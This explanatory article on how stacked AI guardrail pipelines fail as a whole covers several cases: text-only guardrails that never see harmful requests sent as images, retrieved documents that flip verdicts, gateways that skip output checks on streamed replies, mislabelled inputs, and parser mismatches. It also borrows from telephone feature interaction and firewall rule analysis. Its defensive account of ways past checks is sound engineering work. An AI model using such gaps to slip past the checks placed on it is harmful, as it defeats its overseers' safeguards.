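# Interaction failures in stacked AI guardrails

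## What a guardrail pipeline is and how it can fail as a whole

A guardrail is a check that developers place around an AI model. It receives a request before it reaches the model, or a reply before it reaches the user, and returns a verdict: pass the text, block it, rewrite it, or escalate the case to a slower or stronger check or to a person. Many applications run several guardrails in a row. Each one is a stage, and the stages, the model and the rules that connect them make up a pipeline. A pipeline can give a wrong result even when every stage works as specified. The cause may be the order of the stages, the rule that ends a run early, or data that several stages share.

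### Where the stages sit and what they do

A stage can run before the model call, alongside it or after it. LiteLLM, a gateway that carries requests from applications to models, supports all three positions, according to its *Guardrails* documentation. A guardrail that runs before the call holds the request until it has checked it. One that runs alongside the call checks the request while the model processes it, and the gateway holds the reply until the check finishes. This saves time, but the model may process a request that the guardrail then blocks. A guardrail that runs after the call can check both the request and the reply.

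The simplest stage is a filter, which applies fixed rules such as a list of forbidden words or a pattern that matches email addresses. LangChain's *Guardrails*, the documentation of a toolkit for building AI agents, describes rule-based checks as fast, cheap and predictable, but notes that they may miss subtle violations. Checks that use a model catch more of these but are slower and more expensive.

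Model-based checks come in two common forms. A scorer, usually a small classifier trained for the purpose, gives a text a numerical risk score. *No Free Lunch With Guardrails* (Kumar, Birur and colleagues, 2025) writes the score of a text *y* as *S(y)*, and the text passes if *S(y)* is at most a threshold *τ*. A model judge is a language model that reads the text and a written policy, then answers "accept" or "reject". According to the same paper, judges are typically five to ten times slower than classifiers, which is a reason to run the faster checks first.

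A rewriting stage changes the text that later stages receive. LangChain's component for personal data can replace an email address with a label, hide all but the last digits of a card number, or substitute a code computed from the original. It can also block the text instead of rewriting it. LangChain implements escalation as human approval. The agent pauses before it sends an email or deletes a database and waits for a person to decide.

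### A public example: GOV.UK Chat

The British government's GOV.UK Chat uses the guidance on the government's website to answer questions. It officially launched in the GOV.UK app on 14 May 2026 (Government Digital Service, *Answers in seconds, 24/7*, 2026). Its builders have published a good deal about its stages.

DSIT's *GOV.UK Chat*, an official record that Britain's technology ministry published in October 2025, describes the pilot version. A pattern check first looks for phone numbers, email addresses and card numbers, and rejects the question if it finds any. A language model then classifies the question and chooses how to respond. If the question calls for an answer from guidance, the system retrieves relevant passages and a model writes the answer. Another model call checks the answer for unwanted advice, tone and quality, and the user receives it only if it passes. The developers'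 documentation, *GOV.UK Chat Guardrails*, updated in April 2026, also describes a stage that checks incoming questions for jailbreaks, which are attempts to trick the system into a reply it should not give.

The ministry relies on later stages to catch what earlier ones miss. It says that if personal data gets past the pattern check, the answer check will "very likely" catch any that reappears in the reply. By then, however, the model has already processed the data.

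*Output guardrails* (2024), a record of an early design decision by the team, compares making one model call per rule with making a single call for all the rules. The team chose the single call, which was cheaper and faster, and accepted less transparency and some risk that a complex prompt would fail. It left "order and hierarchy" for later investigation and specifically noted that false alarms should be monitored once the system was live.

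The Government Digital Service's *5 things we learned testing GOV.UK Chat* (2026) reports that all 508 jailbreak attempts over two pilots were stopped. That count can include only attempts that someone recognised, and DSIT acknowledges in its record that no test can guarantee that none will succeed. The post also reports that the system answered 88% of questions within its scope. It does not separate guardrail refusals from failures to find suitable guidance, so the 12% of questions left unanswered cannot be used to measure over-blocking.

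### Two kinds of error, and why teams stack guardrails

Two rates describe how often a guardrail, or a whole pipeline, goes wrong:

- The miss rate is the share of harmful requests that gets through, or P(gets through | harmful).
- The false refusal rate is the share of harmless requests that gets no answer, or P(no answer | harmless).

For a single guardrail, these correspond to the false negative and false positive rates of any yes-or-no classifier, and GovTech, the Singapore government's technology agency, advises teams to evaluate guardrails as classifiers. Reducing one rate tends to raise the other. Lowering a scorer's threshold stops more harmful requests, but also more harmless ones that resemble them, such as medical or legal questions. Kumar and colleagues propose that no guardrail can minimise risk without losing some usefulness or convenience. They work for Enkrypt AI, which sells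 guardrails and entered its own in the comparison, but the trade-off applies to any scorer whose scores for harmful and harmless requests overlap.

Developers stack guardrails to try to get a lower miss rate than any one guardrail can offer. The usual reasoning is that where one safeguard fails, another may still succeed. The second key update to the *International AI Safety Report 2025*, from November 2025, calls this "defence-in-depth". Stacking also combines guardrails that do different jobs, such as a pattern check for card numbers and a judge of harmful intent.

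When several guardrails check the same request, the pipeline needs a rule for combining their verdicts. Perhaps the most common is the any-block rule, under which a single block stops the request. Pipelines that use this rule usually also short-circuit, which means the run ends at the first block and later stages never receive the request. Talk Box, a Python library, works this way, but if a guard rewrites the text instead of blocking it, the rewritten text goes on to the remaining guards. The AI module of Drupal, a system for building websites, instead adds up scores across guardrails and compares the total with a threshold.

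Under the any-block rule, an extra stage can only stop more requests. The pipeline's miss rate should therefore be no higher than the lowest miss rate of any single stage, and its false refusal rate should be no lower than the highest false refusal rate of any single stage. This holds only if each stage receives the same text and surrounding data as when its makers measured it alone, which is a large assumption in a real pipeline.

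### The running example

In a hypothetical assistant with five stages, four handle the request before the model call and one handles the reply. The any-block rule applies, and a block ends the run.

| Stage | What it does | Harmful requests caught | Harmless requests blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Personal-data masker | Replaces names, addresses and account numbers with placeholders, and keeps a list for restoring them | – | – |
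| Fast filter | Compares the text with fixed words and patterns | 80% | 2% |
| Scorer | Returns a risk score, which a threshold turns into a verdict | depends on threshold | depends on threshold |
| Model judge | Reads the request and the conversation so far against a written policy | 90% | 5% |
| Output check | Examines the model's reply before the user receives it | – | – |

The rates are invented for illustration, and each describes one stage working alone on the original text. Out of 1,000 harmful requests, the filter would miss 200 and the judge 100. Out of 1,000 harmless ones, the filter would refuse 20 and the judge 50. Multiplying the two miss rates gives the share of harmful requests that would pass both stages, 2%, only if the stages miss requests independently of each other.

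### When the parts work and the whole does not

If the judge reads a plainly harmful request and passes it, the judge itself is at fault. This is a component failure, and it is already included in the 10% in the table. An interaction failure is a wrong result of the whole pipeline that no stage produces when run alone. If each stage were given the original request by itself and the any-block rule were applied to the verdicts, the result would be right.

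One kind of interaction failure is a gap, where the pipeline lets through something that one of its stages would have caught on its own. Suppose a user asks the assistant for a post that humiliates a former colleague and gives the colleague's full name. The judge's policy forbids harassment of identifiable private people but allows jokes about nobody in particular. The masker replaces the name with a placeholder, as designed, so the judge receives a request that targets no identifiable person and passes it. The model writes the post, the output check finds only the placeholder, and the application then restores the name from the masker's list. The judge would have blocked the request if it had received the original text.

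The opposite kind is double-blocking, in which one stage causes or repeats a refusal because it reacts to another stage's block or rewriting. LangChain's sample keyword filter bans the word "malware", and when it blocks a request it adds a message about "inappropriate content" to the conversation. Suppose the fast filter of the running example does the same. A user asks how to recognise malware on a laptop and gets a refusal, which is an ordinary component failure, one of the filter's 2%. The user then asks how to tell whether a program is dangerous, and the filter passes this question. The judge would have passed it too with a clean history, but it also reads the conversation so far, finds a refusal for inappropriate content followed by a rewording, and classifies the new question as an attempt to get round the block.

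Both cases are constructed, but LiteLLM's documentation describes a similar one from practice. Some client programs send a long system prompt (the developer's standing instructions to the model) with every request. Since a recent version, the guardrails in LiteLLM's gateway also scan the system prompt on one of its routes, so a strict filter for prompt attacks can block a request even when the user's own words are harmless. A setting that excludes the system prompt from the scan fixes this.

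Safety engineers drew this distinction long before language models had guardrails. In *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations*, Dulac, Marais and Leveson (2011) point out that accidents can happen when working components interact unsafely. They are also wary of redundant safeguards, because they add complexity, and prefer measures that simplify the system. Their example is the Fermi demonstration reactor in Michigan, which came close to a meltdown in 1966 when a piece of zirconium, installed as an extra safety feature, broke off and stopped the flow of coolant. That accident involved a broken part, which an interaction failure does not require.

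System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) is a hazard analysis method from the same school. Its handbook, as quoted in *An LLM-Integrated Framework for Completion, Management, and Tracing of STPA* (2025), treats a control action as unsafe if it is missing, is wrong in itself, comes too early, too late or out of order, or stops too soon. A misplaced masker would count as an action out of order, and a short-circuit that skips a needed check would count as one that stops too soon.

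### The feature interaction problem

The closest precedent is telephone software. Computer-controlled exchanges, which appeared in the 1960s, let companies sell optional features on top of the basic call. *Feature interaction* (Calder, Kolberg and colleagues, 2003) describes how companies added these features over time, usually through different developers, who built and tested each one in isolation. The features then altered one another's behaviour.

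Call screening and call forwarding are the standard example of an interaction failure. Alice has a feature that blocks calls from her phone to Carol, and Bob has one that forwards his calls to Carol when his line is busy. If Alice calls Bob while he is busy, the exchange connects her to Carol, so the forwarding works but defeats the screening. If the exchange does not forward the call, the screening works but the forwarding fails. Repairing either feature does not resolve the conflict, because somebody has to decide which one should take priority.

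An example in *FAQ Sheet on Feature Interaction* (Zave, 1999) is even closer to the gap in the running example. Carol blocks calls from Alice. Alice calls Bob, whose forwarding feature passes the call to Carol and changes the caller's address to Bob's, because Bob is responsible for that part of the call. Carol's blocking feature reads Bob's address and lets the call through. As with the masker, the change was sensible in itself, but it replaced the one piece of information that a later check depended on.

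Zave, who worked on the problem at AT&T, also insists that some interactions are good, and that the line between good and bad is often subjective. The same is true of guardrails. For example, a masker can hide the card number in a harmless question, so that a later filter doesn't refuse the question for containing one. A builder who removed every influence of one stage on another would lose such benefits.

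The analogy is limited because a forwarding feature either forwards a call or does not, whereas scorers and judges are sometimes wrong even on their own. A bad result from a guardrail pipeline is therefore not enough to determine whether a component or an interaction caused it.

The number of combinations is a problem in both fields. Calder and colleagues describe a "combinatorial explosion" of scenarios as features multiply, and conclude that neither manual inspection nor simple testing can cope with it. Even the small running example has ten pairs among its five stages, and its four input stages can be ordered in 24 ways. Thresholds and the state of the conversation add more combinations. Testing each stage separately covers none of these combinations, and *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (2026), a study of stacked defences against jailbreaks, concludes that a stack whose members were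 each evaluated alone "has no measured robustness". The GOV.UK Chat team evaluated both the individual components and the system from end to end, according to the Government Digital Service's *Developing GOV.UK Chat* (2026).

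## Checking what each guardrail actually receives

Before choosing thresholds or ordering the stages, a builder needs to trace which text reaches each stage and in what form. This can differ by route, because typed questions, uploaded files, spoken messages and calls to outside tools may each pass through different code. Replies sent whole may also pass through different code from replies sent piece by piece.

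Suppose a user in the running example uploads a photograph of a letter and types "please answer this". The fast filter compares those three words with its patterns, the judge checks them against its policy, and both pass the request. The model can read images, so it answers the letter. Both stages classified the text they received correctly, but their catch rates of 80% and 90% do not apply to requests contained in images.

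### Accurate guardrails that contribute nothing

Zhang, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *0%, 45%, or 99%*, sent guardrails 100 harmful requests from a public benchmark, each once as typed text and once as an image of the same words with a fixed placeholder in the text field. The wording was plain in both forms, so disguise could not explain a miss. WildGuard and Llama Guard 3, which accept only text, blocked 100 and 81 of the typed requests respectively, and none of the images. GuardReasoner-VL, which also accepts images, blocked 99 in each form.

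The two text-only guardrails gave the same verdict on all 300 images tested, so the verdict carried no information about the request. They blocked none of the 100 images of harmful requests, which alone would look like very poor accuracy. When the researchers repeated the test with 200 harmless requests, half of them chosen because they resemble harmful ones, the guardrails blocked none of those either. On typed text, the same guardrails distinguished harmful from harmless requests well. WildGuard's block rate was 87 percentage points higher for harmful requests than for ordinary harmless ones, and Llama Guard 3's was 80 points higher.

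The failure occurs because neither guardrail has an image input, and the test software discards the image before it calls them. More training or a lower threshold would not help, because the classifier never receives the image.

How much harm follows depends on the model behind the guardrail. Zhang and colleagues measured attack success, the share of harmful requests that draw a harmful reply. Pixtral-12B, a model that answers many such requests, had an attack success of 60% on the images with no guardrail, 59% and 61% with the two text-only guardrails, and 2% with GuardReasoner-VL. A guardrail that reads images can therefore prevent most of these harmful replies, though the researchers note that wider coverage also leads to more refusals of harmless requests.

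### Separating the guardrail's blocks from the model's refusals

A guardrail that contributes nothing is easy to overlook, because models also refuse harmful requests themselves. In one comparison on the image requests, Zhang and colleagues placed a guardrail in front of InternVL3-8B. With the guardrail that reads images, the pipeline refused all 100 requests, 99 of which the guardrail blocked. With a text-only guardrail, the pipeline still refused 91, but the guardrail blocked none and all the refusals came from the model.

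The method for separating the two relies on a simple fact about how these guardrails block. When one of them blocks a request, the pipeline returns a fixed refusal text and never calls the model. A refusal therefore comes from the guardrail or from the model, never from both. The researchers counted the guardrail's blocks by finding every reply identical to the fixed text. They then had a judge model read the remaining replies and count the refusals among them. If *G* is the number of guardrail blocks and *M* the number of model refusals, the guardrail's own share is

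*G* / (*G* + *M*).

The match has to be exact because a looser comparison could count a model's similarly worded refusal as a block. The method needs no new calls to the guarded model, so an evaluator can apply it to replies stored from earlier tests.

Zhang and colleagues applied it to WildGuard in front of two models. In two of the three settings, the attacker disguised the request in text. The researchers used two kinds of disguise, with 100 prompts for each combination of model and disguise.

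| What WildGuard received | Guardrail blocks | Model refusals | Guardrail's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| A placeholder, with the request in an image | 0 | All refusals | 0% |
| The disguised request, as the attacker sent it | 28–30 | 34–44 | 41–45% |
| The plain request behind the disguise | 98 | About 1 | 99% |

The last row cannot occur in deployment, because the guardrail receives only what the attacker sends. It can occur in an evaluation if the test software keeps the original request next to the disguised one and gives the guardrail the original. This made the pipeline look far safer, with an attack success rate of 1%, compared with 25–48% when WildGuard received the disguised text. The researchers designed this analysis after collecting the first data, but then registered their predictions and confirmed them on 20 new combinations.

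The same mistake can inflate the measured benefit of other defences. In ECSO, the model checks its own reply and writes a new one if it finds harm. Its largest measured benefit was a 63-point fall in attack success, when the software supplied the original request. When the software supplied the text an attacker would really send, the fall was 3 points and not statistically significant. Zhang and colleagues traced the problem to code that fills every step from a single prompt field. They also found a widely used benchmark that stores both texts side by side without marking which is which, but found no other published result inflated by this problem.

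The guardrail's share does not measure how much harm the guardrail prevents, since the model might have refused some of the blocked requests anyway. Measuring that requires a comparison with the same model without a guardrail. When WildGuard read the disguised text, it lowered attack success by 9 to 20 points, and the reduction was significant in three of the four combinations. The study used a small set of models and guardrails, and it cautions against applying the exact figures to other systems. When judging a pipeline, it is useful to ask what text the guardrail read during the evaluation and whether it will read the same text in use.

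### When retrieved documents change the verdict

A guardrail may also receive the right request surrounded by other text. Many assistants use retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), which searches a collection of documents and adds the best matches to the user's question before the model answers. A guardrail that runs before this step receives only the question, while one that runs after it may also receive several pages of reference material.

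*RAG Makes Guardrails Brittle?* (She, Peterson and colleagues, 2025) tested whether adding harmless documents changes a guardrail's verdict. The researchers collected 6,795 harmful questions from seven benchmarks and added five Wikipedia passages to each. The guardrails were three versions of Llama Guard and two of OpenAI's gpt-oss models. For the input check, each guardrail judged the question with and without the passages. For the output check, each guardrail judged 54,179 replies written by eight models, first alongside the question alone and then alongside the question with its passages.

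The researchers call a changed verdict a flip, and the flip rate is the share of cases that flip. They can calculate it without correct labels because it measures consistency rather than accuracy. For the input check, the flip rate averaged 10.9% and ranged from 3% to 24% across the guardrails. Since every question was harmful, the researchers could also tell which flips were errors. On average, 72% of flips turned a correct verdict into a wrong one, and the miss rate rose by 7.3 percentage points. For the output check, the flip rate averaged 8.4%. People examined 150 of those flips and found that 64% turned a correct verdict into a wrong one.

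A single added passage was enough to flip many verdicts, and further passages flipped few more. Random passages also flipped verdicts, though for most of the output checks they flipped fewer than relevant passages did. A different search method lowered the flip rates but did not eliminate flips.

Results on harmless questions suggest that encyclopaedia text pushes input guardrails towards "safe". When the researchers added such text to 1,569 questions that sound dangerous but are safe, input verdicts flipped in about 14% of cases. Only a third of these flips were errors, and most corrected a false alarm. With harmful questions, the same push would make the guardrails more likely to miss the danger. The researchers suggest that the guardrails may associate informational text with safe content, or may default to "safe" when a longer text makes them less certain.

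The same guardrail can also behave differently in different positions, so a result from one position is weak evidence about the other. Llama Guard 4 had the highest flip rate of the five guardrails as an input check, but the lowest of the three Llama Guards as an output check.

Two general repairs helped only a little. Having the larger gpt-oss model reason more reduced flips by about 0.5 points on input and 1.5 points on output. An instruction to ignore the retrieved passages reduced flips for three of the five input checks and all five output checks, but it raised the share of flips that were errors for four of the input checks.

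These results support running an input check on the user's question before retrieval. Such a check never receives the documents, which may themselves contain harmful instructions. A separate check on the documents could cover this risk, but the study used only harmless passages, so it does not measure how well that would work.

Some stages cannot work without reference material. A grounding check, for example, compares a reply with its source and blocks claims that the source does not support. LiteLLM's *Bedrock Guardrails* describes how the LiteLLM gateway connects to the grounding check in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails, a hosted guardrail service. By default the gateway sends only the model's reply, so the grounding policy "never blocks anything". An optional setting supplies the system prompt as the source and the latest user message as the question. A single rule such as "send every stage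 the full conversation" would therefore not suit both a harm classifier and a grounding check.

### Guardrails that need structured text

Some guardrails act only on text in a particular form. This may explain a result from *NRT-Bench* (Lee, Choi and colleagues, 2026), a test of AI agents in a simulated nuclear control room. Five agents running on the same language model act as the operating team. An attacker sends them up to ten messages in a session, for example while posing as a manager or supplier. The attack succeeds if the plant loses one of six critical safety functions, such as the removal of heat from the core. The simulator, rather than a model judge, determines this from the state of the plant.

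The researchers compared no optional guardrails with a stack of ten. The stack included checks on a sender's authority, a rule that two agents must agree on high-impact actions, and a requirement to cite a written procedure. They tested both configurations in two plant scenarios, with and without a safety adviser among the agents. With GPT-5.4 mini as the model, the ten layers lowered average attack success from 27.1% to 20.2%. With Claude Haiku 4.5, average attack success rose from 36.4% to 38.5%.

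Lee and colleagues suggest that the layers need structured output to act on, such as a formal action request, a cited procedure or an escalated decision. They think Claude Haiku 4.5 produced more of its harmful turns as ordinary prose, which the classifier did not detect. If so, the guardrails were sound but received text in a form they could not use. The researchers call this mechanism plausible but did not test it separately.

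Other explanations are possible. All the agents shared one model, so changing the model also changed the safety adviser. In the logs, the adviser running on Claude Haiku 4.5 approved many requests that the one running on GPT-5.4 mini had vetoed. The attacks also differed, because the researchers generated new messages for each model in this part of the study.

The averages are also uncertain. Each comes from about 287 sessions, so the standard error of each difference is roughly 3.5 to 4 points even if every session is independent. The rise of 2.1 points is well within what chance could produce, and the fall of 6.9 points is only about two standard errors. The researchers used a single random seed, and they warn that the largest effects need repeated runs. The effect also varied between settings for the same model, ranging from a fall of 16.7 points to a rise of 5.6 for GPT-5.4 mini.

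The study therefore does not show that ten guardrails make Claude Haiku 4.5 less safe. It does give a good reason to repeat the trace after changing models, since a new model may write its actions in a form that existing stages do not recognise.

### Routes that skip or delay a check

ECSO, the self-checking defence that Zhang and colleagues tested, runs its check only if the request includes an image. It returned the model's first reply unchanged on all 100 text-only requests, but attaching an irrelevant image switched the check on. An attacker controls whether the request includes an image, which has nothing to do with whether the request is harmful.

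Documentation for commercial products describes many similar conditions, and streaming is a common one. A streaming application shows a reply piece by piece while the model is still generating it, but an output check may need the whole text. The pipeline can hold the reply until the check finishes, show it while the check runs, or skip the check.

Two gateways skip the output check when replies are streamed. According to TrueFoundry's *AI Gateway Guardrails Overview*, the company's gateway applies no output guardrails to streamed replies. MuleSoft's *Amazon Bedrock Guardrails Policy* describes the same behaviour in a gateway that connects to Amazon's service. Streamed replies pass through unchecked even if the builder has switched on checks for replies. In TrueFoundry's gateway, one field in the request turns on streaming. If the running example used such a gateway, setting that field would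 remove the output check and leave the other four stages in place.

Other products check streamed text, but perhaps too late. OpenAI's *Streaming vs Blocking*, in its guardrail toolkit's documentation, explains that output checks run in parallel with a streamed reply. Violating text may therefore appear briefly before a check stops it. The toolkit's default setting avoids this by finishing all the checks before showing any text.

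LiteLLM also holds the whole reply by default when it uses Amazon's service. A builder can instead let the text through and scan it once at the end. If that scan finds a violation, the gateway replaces the normal ending with a block message, but the user has already seen the text. LiteLLM describes this mode as "detect-and-log, not prevention". Builders can also have the gateway scan the accumulated text at intervals, by default after every fifth piece. This can stop a bad reply partway, but it requires more scans and pauses the stream unless they run in the background.

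In its own streaming mode, Amazon's service by default holds and scans each group of pieces of a reply before sending them on, according to AWS's *Configure streaming response behavior to filter content*. The same guardrail can therefore check a streamed reply before the user sees it, afterward, or never, depending on the software that connects it to the application.

### Wrong labels and missing content

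Text can reach the right stage with the wrong label. Amazon's service lets builders set different rules for requests and replies, so the caller has to state which one it is sending. AWS's *Use the ApplyGuardrail API in your application* instructs developers to label user text INPUT and model replies OUTPUT, but on one route LiteLLM labelled both INPUT.

In GitHub pull request 26144, *fix(bedrock_guardrails): use Bedrock OUTPUT source for apply_guardrail when scanning model responses*, the LiteLLM developer shivamrawat1 (2026) described the fault and proposed a repair. LiteLLM labelled model replies as INPUT when it sent them to Bedrock. If a builder had correctly set a rule for replies only, such as a block on people's names, Bedrock did not apply it to text with that label, as designed. It returned a verdict of no action, and the user received the reply.

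This fault affected only replies sent whole. The code for streamed replies used the correct label, so a team that tested only streamed replies would have missed the fault. On TrueFoundry's gateway, the same tests would have shown that the output checks were missing. An automated review of the pull request found that an existing test for replies contained no text to check, so it never called Amazon's service. The developer added two tests, one for the label on requests and one for replies. NewReleases, a site that tracks software updates, lists the repair in a later version of LiteLLM. An earlier list on the site includes a related fix for guardrails that were attached to a particular model and did not run at all on replies sent whole.

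A guardrail may also never receive some kinds of content. Amazon's service has no content type for tool calls, which are a model's instructions to outside programs, or for tool descriptions, so by default LiteLLM sends it only message text and tool results. Optional settings turn tool calls and descriptions into ordinary text for the scan. LiteLLM refuses to load a guardrail that combines either setting with a check that runs alongside the model call, because such a check cannot do the extra scan. This is useful because the builder sees an error at once instead of unknowingly leaving content unscanned.

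By default, the LiteLLM gateway similarly rejects most requests with attachments that Amazon's service cannot scan, such as PDFs or audio recordings, but the builder can choose to let such files through. One route that passes requests directly to Amazon's models has no attachment check.

Another setting to check is how much of the conversation each stage receives. By default, TrueFoundry sends guardrails every message except the system prompt, but a builder can limit this to the last message or the last few. Sending fewer messages saves work but can miss content when an agent adds several messages at once. For example, if a request adds a tool result followed by a user message, a guardrail that receives only the last message won't check the tool result. TrueFoundry says its connection to Amazon's service sends only the last message, unlike its general default.

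Two stages on the same gateway can also read different versions of one conversation. LiteLLM has settings that exclude system prompts and tool results from scanning, but they work only on certain routes and with certain guardrails. Other guardrails read the raw request directly and ignore the settings. A builder who turns off scanning of tool results may therefore turn it off for only some stages.

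Logs help to find such gaps if they record enough. LiteLLM can include in a reply a list of the guardrails that ran, which is empty if none did, but streamed replies don't include this list. MuleSoft adds headers to each checked reply to show which phase made the decision. These records might not have exposed the labelling fault, because that check did run and return a verdict. A log of the text that each stage received, with its label, would have been more useful. TrueFoundry's request traces, for example, include the input and output of each guardrail.

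Product documentation is good evidence that these gaps exist, but not of how often they affect live systems. Defaults also change between versions, so a trace made for one version may be wrong for the next.

### When two stages parse the same message differently

Two stages may extract different text from identical data. Each stage has to parse the message to work out where each field begins and ends and what it contains. If a guardrail and the model's software follow different parsing rules, the guardrail can approve one message while the model acts on another. Engineers of email and web servers encountered this problem long before guardrails existed.

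In email systems, one component checks whether a message really comes from the domain it names, and another displays the sender to the reader. If they interpret the message differently, the server may verify one sender while the reader sees another. In *Composition Kills*, Chen, Paxson and Jiang (2020) looked for such differences through manual analysis and tests from the outside, and found 18 types of attack that evaded authentication. They tested 10 popular email providers and 19 mail programs, and every one was vulnerable to some of the attacks.

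Web traffic has the same weakness. A request often passes through a proxy, an intermediate server that can filter it, before it reaches the server that answers. In *T-Reqs* (2021), Jabiyev, Sprecher and colleagues automatically generated many variations of web requests and used them to test 10 popular servers, proxies and content delivery networks in combination. Some pairs processed the same request differently, in ways an attacker could use to slip a hidden request past the proxy.

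The fix is to parse the message only once. One component decodes it into clearly separated fields, and every later stage, including the model, uses those fields instead of the original data, so two parsers cannot disagree. If the component cannot parse the message, it stops the request.

LiteLLM has adopted part of this approach for tool calls. Their arguments are often in JSON, which allows the same character to be written in more than one way. The gateway decodes the arguments before sending them to Amazon's service, so that an unusual form cannot hide text from the scan. It also blocks arguments nested too deeply to scan. This brings the scanned text closer to what the tool will use, although the tool still does its own parsing.

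Stages can also attribute the same text to different authors. Some client programs insert messages marked as system instructions into the middle of a conversation. On one of its routes, LiteLLM treats these messages as client input and scans them even if the builder has excluded the main system prompt from scanning. In one mode of its connection to Amazon's service, it submits all input as user content so that a false system label cannot exempt a passage from the prompt-attack check.

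A shared parse gives every guardrail the same field boundaries and the same record of who supplied each field. A keyword filter, a model judge and the main model may still interpret the same sentence differently. If one stage rewrites the text, later stages also receive a different version from the one earlier stages checked.

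## Finding order conflicts among fixed rules, as in firewalls

Once a builder knows what each stage receives, they next decide the order of the checks. For fixed rules, this problem has an exact solution, which network engineers worked out for firewalls. A firewall controls which packets (small units of data) may enter or leave a network. Because its rules are fixed, a program can compute which packets each rule matches and find every place where the order of the rules affects the result.

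### The first matching rule decides

A firewall rule consists of conditions and an action, usually "allow" or "deny". The conditions typically cover five fields of a packet: the protocol, the source address and port, and the destination address and port. A port is a number that identifies a service, such as 25 for email. The firewall checks each packet against the rules in order, applies the action of the first rule whose conditions all match, and skips the rest. If no rule matches, it applies a default, often "deny". In *FIREMAN*, Yuan, Mai and colleagues compare this to a chain of "if" and "else if" statements in a program.

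In their two-line example, the first rule allows all outbound traffic of one protocol from a company's network. The second denies such traffic from part of that network to a port that a computer worm used as a back door. The second rule is correct by itself but never takes effect, because the first already allows every packet the second would deny.

Some firewalls instead read the whole list and apply the last matching rule, as Zaliva (2009) describes in *Applying static code analysis to firewall policies for the purpose of anomaly detection*. To block all incoming traffic except on port 22, a last-match list starts with the general block and ends with the exception, whereas a first-match list needs the exception first. A first-match firewall that used the last-match list unchanged would block port 22 as well. Anyone who writes ordered rules for a guardrail needs to know which convention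 the software follows.

### The four conflicts

Al-Shaer and Hamed (2004), in *Discovery of policy anomalies in distributed firewalls*, aimed to identify every conflict that can occur within one firewall or between several. Al-Shaer, Hamed and colleagues (2005), in *Conflict Classification and Analysis of Distributed Firewall Policies*, formally define these conflicts. Four of the definitions concern pairs of rules in the same list, and a short rule list from Hu, Ahn and Kulkarni (2012), in *Detecting and Resolving Firewall Policy Anomalies*, has examples of all four. The list is shown below with plain names in place of the numerical addresses. TCP and UDP are the two main protocols, and port 53 is for looking up internet names.

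| Rule | Protocol | From | To | Port | Action |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | UDP | Office B | Network X | 53 | Deny |
| 2 | UDP | Any office | Network X | 53 | Deny |
| 3 | TCP | Any office | Network Y | 25 | Allow |
| 4 | TCP | Office A | Section 1 of network Y | 25 | Deny |
| 5 | Any | Office A | Anywhere | Any | Allow |

Let *M*(*i*) be the set of packets that fit rule *i*, whether or not an earlier rule decides them first. If rule *i* comes before rule *j*, the four conflicts are:

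| Conflict | How the match sets relate | Actions | In the list |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shadowing | *M*(*j*) ⊆ *M*(*i*) | Different | Rule 3 shadows rule 4 |
| Generalization | *M*(*i*) ⊂ *M*(*j*) | Different | Rule 5 generalizes rule 4 |
| Correlation | They overlap, but neither contains the other | Different | Rules 2 and 5 |
| Redundancy | One contains the other | Same | Rule 2 makes rule 1 redundant |

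A rule is shadowed when an earlier rule with the opposite action covers everything it matches, so the later rule never applies. For example, rule 4 is meant to stop office A from sending mail to section 1, but rule 3 lets that mail through.

Generalization is the same relation in the opposite order, with the narrow rule before the broad one. This is the normal way to write an exception. Rules 4 and 5 together mean "allow everything from office A except mail to section 1", although rule 3 keeps the exception from taking effect here.

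In a correlation, two rules match some of the same packets, but each also matches packets that the other does not. Rule 2 covers all offices but only one service, while rule 5 covers all services but only one office. Both match name lookups from office A to network X, and the earlier rule applies to those packets.

A rule is redundant if removing it would change nothing. A later rule is always redundant if an earlier one with the same action covers it. An earlier rule that a later one covers, such as rule 1, is redundant only if no rule between them takes the opposite action on any of its packets.

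Swapping two rules can change what the firewall allows. Swapping rules 3 and 4 makes it deny mail from office A to section 1 instead of allowing it. Swapping rules 2 and 5 makes it allow name lookups from office A to network X instead of denying them.

The second swap also affects mail, because it puts rule 5 before rules 3 and 4. Even if the administrator later moves rule 4 ahead of rule 3, rule 5 will still allow the mail that rule 4 should stop. Hu and colleagues therefore group conflicts that share rules and resolve each group together.

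### How a program finds the conflicts

The basic procedure takes each pair of rules and makes three comparisons:

1. **Match sets.** The program compares the rules field by field. If any field has no value in common, no packet can match both rules, and the pair cannot conflict. If every field of one rule is equal to or narrower than the same field of the other, the broader rule contains the narrower one. If one rule is narrower in some fields and broader in others, the two partly overlap.
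2. **Actions.** If the actions are the same and one rule contains the other, the program checks for redundancy. If the actions differ, the pair conflicts.
3. **Order.** If one rule contains the other and the actions differ, the program reports shadowing when the broader rule comes first and generalization when the narrower one does. A partial overlap with different actions is a correlation in either order.

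Rules 3 and 4 have the same protocol and port, but rule 4 has a narrower source and destination, so rule 3 contains rule 4. Their actions differ and the broader rule comes first, so the program reports shadowing.

A list of *n* rules has *n*(*n* − 1)/2 pairs, so this list has ten. Al-Shaer and colleagues speed up the search by storing the rules in a tree, in which rules with the same field values share branches. In their worst case, checking 90 rules took about a quarter of a second on a 400 MHz computer.

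Yuan and colleagues calculate with whole sets of packets, so their program covers every possible packet without sending any. Testing with sample packets could not give the same assurance, because the five fields allow 2¹⁰⁴ combinations, or about 2 × 10³¹, with the field sizes that Zaliva lists.

Checking rules only in pairs, however, can miss cases where several rules jointly shadow another. *Misconfiguration Management of Network Security Components* (Cuppens, Cuppens-Boulahia and García-Alfaro, 2005) gives an example with three rules. The first allows addresses 10 to 50, the second allows 40 to 90, and the third denies 30 to 80. Neither of the first two covers the third's whole range alone, but together they do, so the third never takes effect. Al-Shaer and colleagues split partly overlapping ranges before comparing rules, which should expose such cases, but Alfaro, Cuppens and Cuppens-Boulahia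 (2008), in *Aggregating and Deploying Network Access Control Policies*, object that Al-Shaer and colleagues give no specific algorithm for the splitting.

Pairwise checks can also report more conflicts than there are faults to fix. *Distributed Firewalls and IDS Interoperability Checking Based on a Formal Approach* (Karoui, Ben Ftima and Ben Ghezala, 2013) gives an example with four rules, the first of which covers everything the other three match. The paper lists five conflicts, yet the first rule determines the outcome for every packet involved.

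Hu and colleagues avoid both problems by dividing the traffic into segments whose packets all match exactly the same rules. Their five-rule list produces seven segments. Only two match rules with different actions: the name lookups that match rules 2 and 5, and the mail that matches rules 3, 4 and 5. An administrator can then decide what should happen to each.

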